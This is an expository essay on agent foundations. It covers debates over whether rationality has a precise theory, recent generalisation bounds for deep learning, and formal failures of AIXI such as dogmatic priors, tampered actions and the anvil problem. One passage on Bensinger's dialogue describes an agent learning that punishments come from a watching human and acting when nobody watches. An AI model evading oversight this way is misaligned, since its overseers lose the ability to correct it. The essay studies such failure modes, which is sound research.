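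In his comparison with fitness, Ngo was right that nobody can derive fitness from an organism's traits by a simple formula, but it does not follow that fitness has no place in an exact theory. Expected utility theory similarly gives an exact rule for choosing an action, but the probabilities and rewards have to come from elsewhere. AIXI goes further than the Price equation because its universal prior supplies the probabilities too, though only after someone has picked a universal machine.

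### A simple theory of complicated minds

Kosoy agreed that brains are messy, since many details of how they work come from the limits of biological hardware, the places where animals evolved, or accident. But she wanted a theory of the whole space of possible minds, in which brains are only one arbitrary point. Africa is likewise one continent among all those in the universe. No simple equation gives its coastline, but the fairly simple physics of planets determines which shapes of continent are possible and which are likely. On this view, one should expect to find no formula for a particular animal's fitness or a particular person's thinking.

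Another participant in the debate made the related point that a full account of how birds work would be enormously complicated, but people didn't need to know most of it to build machines that fly faster and carry more than any bird.

Kosoy also gave a reason to expect a theory of rationality to be simple. People use rationality to find the correct theory of physics, so in one sense rationality comes before physics, and Ockham's razor should apply to it at least as strongly. Ngo doubted this because a tool can be more complex than what it helps to explain. For example, people can use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses, though mathematics is much more complex than the game. He added that most human reasoning consists of linking vague concepts and recognising useful patterns, which nobody is close to formalising.

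The analogy with planets is more persuasive than the argument from Ockham's razor, but it holds only if a theory of possible minds would rule things out. A short description of a whole space is easy to find if it doesn't have to exclude anything. For example, "any finite string of letters" describes every book ever written but is useless for literary criticism. Planetary physics is informative because it rules out possibilities such as a mountain a hundred kilometres high on Earth. A theory of possible minds would likewise have to rule out combinations of ability, speed and size that no design can achieve.

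A commenter who had once agreed with Kosoy changed his mind after reading Ngo's essay. He reasoned that better algorithms get more complicated even for matrix multiplication, a simple problem that involves no biology, so the best algorithms for thinking might be hopelessly complicated. The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. Faster methods take about *n*<sup>2.8</sup> or *n*<sup>2.4</sup> steps, and each is more complicated than the one before. Volker Strassen found the first improvement, which multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, but needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4 additions, in a pattern that few people would guess. A large matrix splits into four blocks, each block into four smaller ones, and so on, so the saving repeats at every level. For matrices with 1,024 rows there are ten levels,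 and the number of multiplications falls from 8<sup>10</sup>, about 1.07 billion, to 7<sup>10</sup>, about 282 million.

Kosoy replied that matrix multiplication probably has either a best possible exponent, reached by an algorithm that mathematicians can find, understand and prove optimal, or algorithms that grow more complex without limit as the exponent approaches its lowest value. In the second case, finding the algorithms may be intractable, and if so, she expected a proof of this that people can follow. Either way, there would be a theory of how good the algorithms can get and what it takes to improve them. She expected the same of intelligence. She added that if the best algorithms for intelligence take a great deal of computation to find, AGI is probably a long way off, because evolution used enormous resources on the search.

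The commenter answered that machine learning can produce a program that works well but is long and hard to prove anything about, and that human intelligence may be like this too. Kosoy thought deep learning was poorly understood because the field was young, and noted that people had engines before they had thermodynamics. Her reply preserves the idea of a simple theory, but the theory is now about the limits on all algorithms, and an exact account of those limits need not describe any good algorithm in a form that people can understand. Her reply also relies on the hope that the facts about the best algorithms have short proofs, which they might not.

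### How much people can build on an imprecise theory

Realism was not a crux for Demski, who thought that rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum but still worth a theory. Biologists regard fitness as important without worrying about exactly how real it is. He compared agent-foundations researchers to people urging biologists to invent the theory of evolution because animals have so much in common that needs explaining. The models in such a theory would be "fake" like evolutionary models, which often assume that generations never overlap and that mates pair at random. He would have contrasted momentum with the bystander effect, the finding in social psychology that people are less likely to help when others are present.

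Filan was more optimistic. He expected a theory of bounded rationality about as neat as electromagnetism, which also needs measured properties of materials before anyone can apply it. Demski doubted this because even AIXI depends on the choice of programming language, and a theory that takes small differences in running time seriously must depend on the hardware as well. Demski also thought that people might one day know how to build an agent from the ground up, and in that sense have a complete mathematical model of it, but still be able to predict its behaviour only roughly. Kosoy suspected that a mathematical law explains this, since predicting a powerful optimiser closely takes about as much optimising ability as the optimiser has.

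Shah accepted that there was more to learn about ideal agents, but doubted that the knowledge would help in time to affect real AI systems. In his analogy, understanding what makes animals fit is fascinating, but someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study animals that have taken them.

Shah's main argument was about layers of abstraction. A programmer who writes *x* + *y* in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about the machine code, logic gates or transistors underneath. Engineers can stack many layers because each one behaves almost exactly as they assume when they build the next. Shah claimed that a theory with imprecise predictions supports only things directly related to it, about one level up. Knowing about natural selection, for instance, is enough to warn doctors that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. He placed AGI at least two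 levels above the theories MIRI works on, because those theories would first have to change machine learning, which would then have to produce AGI. He held this view with "weak confidence".

Precision matters so much here because the chances of error compound across layers. If each layer relies on 20 claims about the layer below, and each claim independently holds with probability 0.9, then one layer works with probability 0.9<sup>20</sup>, about 12 per cent, and three layers all work with probability 0.9<sup>60</sup>, about 0.2 per cent. If each claim holds with probability 0.9999, all three layers work more than 99 per cent of the time.

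Filan answered that engineers can design for failure if they know how large the errors are. A computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail. If three components are each right 90 per cent of the time and fail independently, their majority vote is right 97.2 per cent of the time. But a mistaken theory of rationality would cause errors in the same direction in everything built on it. Filan also cited management advice, which has raised the productivity of companies, and the theory of liberalism, on which people founded a government. Shah counted both as examples of building one level above a theory.

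Demski had two replies of his own. One was kin selection, a substantial theory that depends on the concept of fitness. Its central rule is that natural selection favours helping a relative when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the extra offspring the relative gains and *c* is the offspring the helper gives up. Full siblings have *r* = 1/2, so giving up one offspring to let a sibling have three more satisfies the rule, since 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 > 1. Shah conceded that he had been ignoring such theories and that fitness was a confusing example. He wrote that if people can estimate fitness, they can get very precise predictions from it. But he doubted that rationality would ever have a theory of that quality, and was imagining something closer to theories about why the industrial revolution began in England.

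Demski also replied that confidence need not come from accurate prediction. In computer security, a good argument rests on a few assumptions that are each very likely to be true, and does not require an exact model of the attacker. An encrypted message can be safe no matter who tries to read it, because the key is secret and a certain mathematical problem is hard. Kosoy similarly hoped that a theory of alignment would do for AI safety what complexity theory does for cryptography, by establishing which guarantees are possible and under what conditions.

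Shah objected that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, which is a serious difficulty for Demski's reply. A proof that every agent of a certain kind leaves its off switch alone is of little use until someone shows that a particular trained network is an agent of that kind, and Shah thought this step from theory to machine learning was too long. Demski was pessimistic about finishing the theory in time, but he worked on it because he was even more pessimistic about making AI safe without it. His choice of research therefore depended on how dangerous he thought the alternatives were as well as on how exact a theory could be.

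### Error bounds in deep learning since 2020

To support his doubts, Shah observed in about 2020 that theories of how deep learning generalises gave no tight error bounds, except in special cases far from its main successes. A generalisation bound is a guarantee about how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on the data it learned from. A simple version uses the same weighting as AIXI. Let ℓ(*h*) be the number of bits needed to describe the model *h*, in a code where no description is the beginning of another, and let *n* be the number of independent training examples. Give each possible model a share 2<sup>−ℓ(*h*)</sup> of a small permitted probability of failure δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

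$$\text{error on new data} \;\le\; \text{error on training data} + \sqrt{\frac{\ell(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose a classifier has a billion 4-bit parameters and has learned from a billion examples. The square root is then about 1.18, so the upper bound on the error rate is at least 118 per cent, which researchers call vacuous. If someone could describe the same classifier with 1 bit per parameter, the square root would fall to 0.59, and the bound could rule out some error rates.

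*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces the progress made in this way. Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound in 2017 for a small network that reads handwritten digits. By 2022 there was a bound of 40.9 per cent on the error rate of a network that classifies photographs, and in 2024 researchers obtained non-vacuous bounds for large language models. Good bounds usually required compressing the model first, so the guarantee applied to the compressed version. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) responds that the compressed models are often models people would want to use, that some newer bounds for language models don't require compression, and that bounds can get tighter as models grow.

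Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a much shorter way to describe a language model. A teacher model learns from real text. A student model then generates candidate batches of text, the teacher is used to select one, and the student trains on it. Anyone with the student's starting state and the same random numbers can repeat the process from a list of the selections, which takes few bits because the two models' predictions are mostly similar. For models trained with an efficient balance of size and data, the list comes to about one bit per parameter. Qiu and colleagues report the best bounds so far for language models with billions of parameters, and the bounds tighten as the models grow. The bounds apply to the student, which is close but not identical to the teacher.

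Shah's observation therefore no longer holds as he stated it, because language models are a main success of deep learning and informative bounds for them exist. An informative bound need not be tight, however. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) calls meaningful bounds for modern networks "notoriously difficult" to derive. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a tight bound on a large model's further training requires compressing the changes into very few parameters. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) claims tight bounds for a narrower task, in which a model judges examples with known labels.

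The judge guarantees, like the simple bound above, also assume that the examples are independent draws from one fixed source. The vacuum robot violates that assumption because the dust it will find tomorrow depends on where it cleaned today. The new results therefore weaken Shah's example more than his guess about embedded agents, since the bounds don't directly apply to such agents.

A theory can also be precise without giving bounds. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue for a "learning mechanics" that accurately predicts average behaviour and gives up worst-case guarantees. They point to simple laws that relate a network's performance to its size and data, and to rules for carrying training settings over from small networks to large ones. They want this mechanics to be the physics of deep learning, alongside a biology that examines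 the parts inside trained networks. An engineer could build on reliable averages, which is what Shah's layers need. Reliable averages would help less with Demski's security arguments, because an attacker, or an agent searching for loopholes, looks for the exceptions. Simon and colleagues also admit that theory still plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning.

### Simple principles or a collection of special cases

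Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár drew a similar contrast eight years before Ngo's essay, in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (2010). They asked how far efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics, and how far they have to be a collection of special-case solutions. Their contrast differs from Ngo's in emphasizing efficiency. General learning algorithms like Solomonoff's, which need unlimited computing power, fit into 100 lines of Python, but this doesn't show that any practical algorithm is as simple.

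Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence from nature weakly favoured simple principles of intelligence, though they called it extremely preliminary. Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, which suggests that evolution can make an animal more intelligent by adding more of the same. If intelligence were a list of separate tricks, that should not work, because having some of the tricks would not make the rest easy to produce. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. On the other hand, people are excellent at seeing and navigating, as their ancestors had to be, but poor at long mental arithmetic.

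They also discussed the "no free lunch" theorems, which bear on Kosoy's hope for a theory of all minds. No learning algorithm does better than any other when performance is averaged evenly over every possible world, so how good a mind is depends on the kinds of regularity its world contains. A theory of possible minds therefore needs an assumption about possible worlds, such as the extra weight that AIXI gives to simple ones.

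Deep learning doesn't fit neatly on either side of their contrast. A one-line rule trains the network by moving every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Nothing about this process is hidden, as Simon and colleagues stress, but the resulting network is very hard to understand. Deep learning's progress is also mixed evidence by the standards of the 2010 report. Larger networks do better, which resembles the finding about brain size that Salamon and colleagues took as evidence for simple principles. But they also expected intelligible AI to come from a conceptual breakthrough rather than from gradually adding hardware. Deep learning suggests treating the simplicity of a mind and the simplicity of the process that produces it as separate questions, since a simple process can produce a complicated mind.

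### A patchwork of partial models

Economists rarely expect one theory to cover their whole subject, and the philosopher Daniel Greco thinks philosophers who study belief and knowledge should often follow their example. In *Idealization in epistemology*, a review of Greco's 2023 book of the same name, Thorstad explains Greco's distinction between ambitious and modest modellers. Ambitious modellers want a single, fully accurate theory of a subject, while modest modellers accept a collection of overlapping models, each partial and somewhat inaccurate, and use judgment to decide which one suits a given purpose. On Greco's account, all models idealise, so an imperfect fit counts against a model only if the critic has a better one.

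An example from the philosopher David Lewis shows how far this approach can go. Lewis once believed that a street ran east to west, that a nearby railway ran north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. People usually describe his mind as holding inconsistent beliefs in separate fragments. Greco would instead describe Lewis as having one consistent set of beliefs when explaining how he used the street, and a different consistent set when explaining how he used the railway. Thorstad finds this hard to accept if there is a fact about what Lewis believed. He also thinks Greco is oddly unwilling to include non-Bayesian models in the patchwork, even though they do better in some areas, such as how people monitor their own memory. Neither criticism applies to the modest method itself, which a person can adopt without denying that there are facts about minds.

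Using separate models for separate problems works for the vacuum robot up to a point. An engineer can plan its cleaning with a model that leaves out the computer in the corner, and plan the ventilation with another that treats the computer only as a source of heat. But if a cleverer route takes so much calculation that the thermostat cuts the power, the engineer needs one model that contains the room, the heat and the choice of route. A patchwork of models is weakest when one decision matters in several of them, and embedded agency is largely about such cases. It is also harder for a patchwork to replace an ideal theory in the study of agency than in economics. Economics can leave unexplained how an economist chooses a model, because that judgment lies outside its subject. But choosing models is part of how an intelligent agent thinks, so a theory of intelligence that omits it is incomplete.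 A sceptic about realism can accept this and conclude that no complete theory exists.

### Computation as the model

Altair models agent foundations on the theory of computation rather than on physics or biology. He cannot think of an experiment that would help his work at this stage, and the theory of computation also developed largely without experiments. What a computer can compute does not depend on whether it is made of valves, silicon or people with pencils, so once mathematicians had the right definition, they could go on without checking it against machines. People worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum computer. Experience still matters on this view. Archimedes could not have discovered the theory of computation, because nothing in his life would have pointed him towards computing machines, but Altair thinks today's researchers have seen enough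 agents to know what they are looking for.

Several readers accepted the comparison as one possibility among others. One suggested that agents might be more like the subjects of complex-systems research, where theorists can prove some neat results but have to simulate or observe most behaviour. A critic argued that computation may be an unusually tidy exception among many concepts that nobody has managed to formalise, and that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. In reply, another reader listed basic ideas that came more from thought than from experiment, including Einstein's work on simultaneity, information theory and Schrödinger's suggestion that genes are an irregular kind of crystal. The critic replied that scientists later tested and corrected those ideas against observations, whereas researchers who cannot think of a relevant experiment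 have no way to learn that they are wrong.

Altair defended himself by saying that after a little more than three years of work he has no theory ready to test yet, and that he intends to apply one when he does. One reader offered a small piece of evidence that such testing is possible. Thinking about Solomonoff's universal prior had led this reader to predict that language models, without special training, would be fairly good at predicting data drawn from it, and they apparently are. The reader said the link is very loose, and the result concerns prediction, where the dualistic theory was already strongest.

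The history of computation also suggests that, in a successful theory of ideal agency, different definitions would turn out to agree. In the 1930s Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others gave quite different definitions of what a person can calculate by following rules, and the definitions all picked out the same functions. That agreement persuaded mathematicians that they had found something and not just invented it. Definitions of ideal agency have not converged like this. For example, Russell and Subramanian's definition and that of Oesterheld and colleagues are both exact but pick out different agents.

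## AIXI: how good its ideal is, and how it fails when the agent can be tampered with

AIXI is a family of definitions, one for each universal machine *U*, and these might not agree with one another either. The simplest way to check is to assume dualism for now, by supposing that the vacuum robot's computer is in a locked cupboard where nothing in the room can affect it.

The choice of machine matters little for prediction. Any universal machine can run another's programs using a compiler, a translating program of fixed length. If the compiler is 100 bits long, each program gets at most 100 bits longer on the new machine. The number of mistakes Solomonoff's predictor makes on a computable sequence of bits is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program for that sequence, so changing machines adds at most a constant to this limit. Mathematicians call such results invariance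 theorems. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI can have no such theorem, and that a badly chosen machine can make it misbehave drastically.

Unlike predictions, actions affect what evidence an agent gets. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, whatever the forecast was. But a robot that never looks under the sofa gets no evidence about the dust there, so it may never correct a false belief about it.

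### A prior that punishes every deviation

Leike and Hutter gave a formal proof of this weakness. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let a policy's value be a weighted average of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Let π be any computable policy, such as cleaning only the strip of floor by the door, and let ξ be the average of all environments under an ordinary universal prior. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the robot follows π. Once the robot does anything else, ν gives a reward of 0 forever.

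A program can generate ν, so it already belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class. Leike and Hutter only raise its weight, with a new average

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where ε is a small positive number. Every environment keeps some probability, so this still counts as a universal prior. Take ε = 0.01. While the robot keeps to its strip, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so nothing it sees can change the ratio of 100 to 1 between them. It therefore gives ν a probability of 1/1.01, about 0.99. Leaving the strip is worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, even if the rest of the room would pay the maximum reward forever. So the robot stays on the strip as long as ξ predicts a value above 0.01 for staying.

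Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. The robot updates its beliefs correctly and maximises expected reward, but it never tests the belief that keeps it by the door. A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI worse than chance at predicting bits. If each correct prediction earns a reward of 1, guessing at random earns 1/2 per bit on average, while a policy that gets one bit in three right earns 1/3. AIXI with a dogmatic prior built around that worse policy will stick to it.

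The bad machine is not very far from the original by the usual measure of distance between machines. With ε = 0.01, programs for the original machine need at most 7 extra bits to run on the bad one. A pure predictor that switched from ξ to ξ′ would increase its total logarithmic loss by less than 8 bits. In the other direction, the compiler has to describe π and ε, so a rule that allows only short compilers would exclude dogmas about complicated policies but not about simple ones such as "do nothing". Leike and Hutter add that such a rule only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine from which to measure.

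They also built a machine on which every policy is optimal. Suppose the agent lives for *m* cycles and has two possible actions. Each program on this machine starts with *m* extra bits, and the machine swaps the agent's action in cycle *k* if the *k*th bit is 1. For every program that rewards one action in a given cycle, another program of the same length rewards the other action equally. These pairs cancel out, so neither action ever looks better than the other. This machine is more artificial. All its programs are longer than *m* bits, and the construction fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

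### What is left of AIXI's optimality

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure is the policy's value in each environment, averaged under the universal prior:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_{\nu}\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Here *w<sub>ν</sub>* is the weight of environment ν. AIXI gets the highest possible score, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls unsurprising because AIXI maximises that score by definition. But this is only guaranteed if AIXI and the measure use the same machine. Suppose AIXI's first action on one machine is to turn left. There is a simple environment in which turning left first leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. If the measure uses another machine, which gives this environment a weight of 0.99,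 this AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some machine makes its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

The realist's defence against the comparison with perfect fitness depends on reasonable weightings agreeing about which agents are best, but Leike and Hutter proved that some universal weightings rank agents in nearly opposite ways. A realist can answer that these weightings are not reasonable, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural, but the realist then needs a principle that separates natural machines from unnatural ones. Markus Müller looked for one in 2010. He imagined each machine simulating others at random, with shorter compilers more likely, and asked how often each machine would appear in the long run. He found that no stable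 set of long-run frequencies exists.

Pareto optimality does not depend on weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is, when the environments include all computable ones. Even a robot that never leaves its dock is Pareto optimal. For any rival policy, there is a first history after which the two act differently. Some environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the robot stays in the dock and 0 forever if it leaves. The rival does worse there, so it cannot do at least as well in every environment. Such environments are very simple, so a much smaller hypothesis class would not remove the problem.

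Some weaker guarantees still hold. While AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of the reward it will get converges to the true value. So the robot by the door will learn exactly how much its strip yields. An agent that cares only about the next reward predicts sequences well on any machine, because no threat of later punishment can influence it. A Bayesian agent will eventually do as well as the best policy if it looks further and further ahead as it ages and its hypothesis class contains only ergodic Markov decision processes. In these environments, the latest observation contains everything relevant and no mistake is permanent.

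AIXI itself has no such guarantee for all computable environments. Laurent Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) gave the first proof that it can fall short. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds phases of exploration to a Bayesian agent, and its average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every computable environment, on any machine. But to do this, it must take exploratory actions that it considers very likely to lose reward or be dangerous. The standard is also easier to meet than it sounds, because it compares the agent with what is still achievable from its current position. For example, a robot that falls into a cellar it cannot leave still meets the standard if it does as well as possible there.

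An agent that explores too little keeps the biases in its prior, but exploring enough to correct them may lead it into a trap it can't escape. This dilemma arises even when the environment can't tamper with the agent's computer, so dualism isn't the cause. A theory of embedded agents would face it too in any world where some mistakes are permanent.

### The anvil problem

Now suppose the cupboard is open and objects in the room can damage the computer. Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI would at some point "drop an anvil" on its own head to see what would happen. His reason, quoted on the wiki page *Anvil Problem*, was that AIXI cannot conceive of an outside event changing how it computes. He made the same prediction about AIXItl, a computable version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time.

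Yudkowsky describes the formula correctly, but it is less clear that AIXI would therefore destroy itself. In Leike and Hutter's framework, an environment can stop sending percepts, which we can interpret as the agent's death, and the agent gets no reward after that. So AIXI can consider that dropping the anvil might end its rewards.

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argues, through a dialogue with an imaginary defender of AIXI, that AIXI would not consider a permanent end to its experiences likely. The defender points out that after seeing 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a Solomonoff predictor might well expect 2 and then zeros forever, so it can predict a permanent end. Bensinger answers that an agent's experiences before it jumps off a cliff do not look like a countdown. Its percepts have always continued and every bad spell has ended, so the simplest programs that fit its history predict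 more of the same. The defender also suggests lowering the agent's reward whenever it lifts an anvil. But AIXI may notice that punishments come only when a person's hand is near a button, conclude correctly that the hand causes them, and lift the anvil when nobody is watching.

A commenter on Bensinger's dialogue described a case in which AIXI could learn to protect its hardware. A single AIXI agent runs on several machines in different places, and the machines share their data. When one is destroyed, the agent's cameras there go dark and its actions there stop having any effect. AIXI can learn this pattern, and will protect the remaining machines if they help it collect reward. So AIXI can come to value its hardware without a concept of its own death. But the example does not cover damage that changes how the agent chooses, because the remaining machines always choose as before.

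### Recomputing what AIXI would have done

Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist who works on the theory of AIXI, studied a case of that kind, in which something intercepts the agent's action and may replace it with another. Standard AIXI cannot detect this, because each program *q* in its formula receives the actions as input and has to account only for the percepts. If tampering turns a right turn into a left turn, the history records a left turn, and AIXI uses the record as if it had chosen to turn left. Wyeth compares AIXI to a person in an armchair who watches a clumsy friend play a video game and then takes over the controller. The person learns something about the game from the friend's mistakes, but the mistakes are not evidence that the game can interfere with the controller.

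This behaviour depends on a detail of the definition. Suppose one defines AIXI as the policy with the highest expected reward from the start. That definition does not settle what AIXI does after a history containing actions it would never have taken, because without tampering such histories never occur. The usual extension is to accept the recorded actions and choose the best next action. Wyeth proposed a different one, which ignores the recorded actions and works out from the percepts alone what AIXI would have done. Write *a*\*<sub>*t*</sub> for the recomputed action in cycle *t* and π for AIXI's policy, with some fixed rule for breaking ties. Then

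$$a^*_t = \pi\bigl(a^*_1 e_1\, a^*_2 e_2 \cdots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1}\bigr)$$

The agent starts with AIXI's first action, adds the first percept, computes the second action, and continues in this way up to the present.

Consider an agent with two buttons. The right button pays 1 and the left pays 0, and the agent is nearly certain of this from the start. A camera shows it which button goes down. Something flips every third press, so that in cycles 3, 6, 9 and so on the agent's choice of one button pushes the other. The two versions might then proceed like this, with R for right and L for left:

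| Cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AIXI chooses | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | R |
| Button that goes down | R | R | L | R | R | L | R | R | L |
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recomputing AIXI chooses | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | L |
| Button that goes down | R | R | L | R | R | L | R | R | R |
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

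Standard AIXI's record shows left presses in cycles 3 and 6, each with reward 0. This fits its belief that left earns nothing, so it keeps choosing right and loses a third of the available reward forever. The recomputing version finds that it chose right in cycles 3 and 6 but saw the left button go down. A program that flips every third press explains this, and so does one in which the left button goes down every third cycle whatever the agent chooses. Trying left in cycle 9 gives up almost no reward, because choosing right no longer earns anything in those cycles. The trial earns a reward of 1, and from then on the agent can choose left in every third cycle and collect the full reward.

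Recomputing its intended actions gives the agent the same record as storing them where nobody could alter them. The recomputing agent does not need that store, but it does need an intact memory of its percepts.

Wyeth proved an exact result about such agents. Take any environment μ and any tampering rule *f*, which may depend on the history and on the action the agent is trying to take. Let μ<sub>*f*</sub> be the environment that includes the tampering, like a room in which somebody has wired the buttons to swap every third time. The modified agent under tampering receives each sequence of percepts with the same probability as standard AIXI would in μ<sub>*f*</sub> without further interference. The two therefore have the same value:

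$$V^{\,f \circ \pi_{\text{off}}}_{\mu} = V^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f}$$

On the left, π<sub>off</sub> is the recomputing policy and *f* ∘ π<sub>off</sub> is that policy after tampering. The proof is short because the agent never uses its record of actions, so the swap affects it the same way whether it happens inside the computer or outside it. If μ and *f* are computable, μ<sub>*f*</sub> is in AIXI's hypothesis class and the grain-of-truth condition holds.

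A version of the theorem holds for any deterministic policy, even a bad one. It implies that tampering is no worse than an ordinary feature of the environment, but it does not guarantee that AIXI handles tampering well. For example, a dogmatic prior can stop AIXI from ever trying the left button in μ<sub>*f*</sub>, in which case the modified agent will not try it either.

Wyeth gives a further argument, though only an informal one, that the robot could learn to avoid the anvil. Before the robot goes free, engineers interfere with its computer in harmless ways, such as briefly blocking a signal. Given what the robot knows of physics, the simplest explanation is that the computer's physical state affects which actions get through. The robot can then infer that an anvil would block them permanently. Without this safe experience, it might have no evidence of the danger until the anvil hit. Bensinger's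 objection still applies to some extent, because some programs reproduce all the harmless episodes but predict no permanent damage. Wyeth has no proof that the robot would give those programs little weight.

The modified agent also does not account for its own approximation errors. A real computer can only approximate AIXI's choices, and with more computing time it may recompute a past choice and get a different answer. The agent could then mistake its earlier error for tampering. It might conclude that more computing power reduces tampering and start to seek it, but Wyeth could not prove this, because the approximations may not converge steadily. The theorem also covers only tampering that responds to actions and percepts, which excludes the thermostat that cuts the power when the computer runs hot, since it responds to the calculation behind an action.

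### One distribution for actions and percepts

An alternative is to stop treating actions as a special input. Wyeth and Hutter studied an agent they call joint AIXI, which applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if one program had produced both. Researchers had commonly assumed that this simple idea fails, but Wyeth could not find a solid formal proof. He and Hutter obtained their proof from a 2011 paper by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, which asked whether a universal predictor can learn the labels in a series of examples when the examples follow no pattern.

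Joint AIXI plans to maximise expected reward, using the probability of the next percept given the history and the next action. Because its hypotheses predict actions as well as percepts, conditioning on an action changes their weights. Suppose a clogged fan and a clean fan are equally likely, and the robot takes the short route with probability 0.8 if the fan is clogged and 0.2 if it is clean. When joint AIXI considers the short route, the probability of a clogged fan rises from 0.5 to 0.8, whereas AIXI's original formula leaves it at 0.5. Updating on its own action in this way makes joint AIXI a kind of evidential decision theorist.

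Joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any hypothesis in its class, so none of those hypotheses describes how the true history arises. The class lacks a grain of truth again, this time because of the agent's own actions. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions, and ask whether the agent's model still learns to predict the percepts.

Wyeth and Hutter's negative result uses nearly the simplest possible environment. The agent sends a 0 or a 1, and the environment returns the same digit as the reward. They showed that for some sequences of actions, the probability the model gives to the correct reward keeps falling below some fixed number less than 1, however long the sequence runs. If that number were 0.9, the probability of the whole series of rewards would shrink by at least a tenth each time, and so approach zero. In AIXI's original model,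 the probability of the correct series never falls below the fixed positive weight given to the copying environment.

The positive result comes from normalising the universal prior, whose probabilities for the next digit can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. Suppose a model gives probability 0.6 to the correct digit and 0.01 to the wrong one, leaving 0.39 for no digit at all. Normalising divides both digits' probabilities by their total, 0.61, which raises the correct digit's probability to about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter proved that with this small change, the model learns to predict any deterministic computable environment that keeps sending percepts, even when an adversary picks the actions.

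Together, the two theorems identify what goes wrong in the copying environment. The original model keeps assigning a substantial probability to there being no next digit. Normalising fixes the failure, which it would not do if the model kept predicting the wrong digit.

The negative result may also have little bearing on how joint AIXI behaves. The action sequences it relies on are all uncomputable, and the best policy in the copying environment is to send 1 every time. If joint AIXI did that, the history would be an endless row of 1s, which a universal predictor soon learns. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the agent may never produce the adversary's sequences, so they do not know whether it acts well in reasonable environments. Nor do they know whether the normalised model can learn environments that involve chance, though they doubt it. Learning to predict percepts is also only part of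 acting well, as the example of the robot with the dogmatic prior shows.

Wyeth and Hutter briefly describe another model. Each hypothesis in it still predicts both actions and percepts, but its weight changes only according to how well it predicts percepts. Up to a constant factor, this model gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as either AIXI's original model or the joint one, so it also learns the copying environment. They describe it as giving some weight to both causal and evidential reasoning, while judging both by the causal standard.

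None of these changes puts joint AIXI inside its own hypothesis class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds that joint AIXI is probably not lower semicomputable, which means that probably no program can compute estimates that rise toward its action probabilities. The histories it produces might then fall outside the class even if the class contains its environment. Wyeth and Hutter think that versions of AIXI with a reflective oracle resolve these problems.

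### The four questions, answered for AIXI

AIXI's exact condition is maximal expected reward under the universal prior, and it applies to histories that AIXI can produce itself. The condition must be extended to cover histories in which something has replaced AIXI's actions, and in the two-button example the choice of extension can reduce the reward by a third.

An agent inside a world of the kind the theory describes cannot meet the condition in any of the three versions. Recomputing past actions lets AIXI learn about interference with its output, but none of the worlds AIXI considers contains the computer that does the recomputing. Joint AIXI has hypotheses about where its actions come from, but all of them are false.

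AIXI specifies behaviour exactly only once someone has chosen a machine and a rule for breaking ties, and the choice of machine can settle almost everything about that behaviour. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy, there is a machine on which AIXI's value is arbitrarily close to that policy's value in every environment.

Each version of AIXI here still assumes some line between agent and world. In standard AIXI, everything that produces or records an action is outside the world. Wyeth's version puts the record of past actions and the link between choice and action inside the world, but leaves the percept memory and the rule for choosing outside. Joint AIXI predicts actions and percepts in the same way, but when it plans, it still compares all its possible actions as if it were free to take any of them.

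## Decision problems in which no agent design is best

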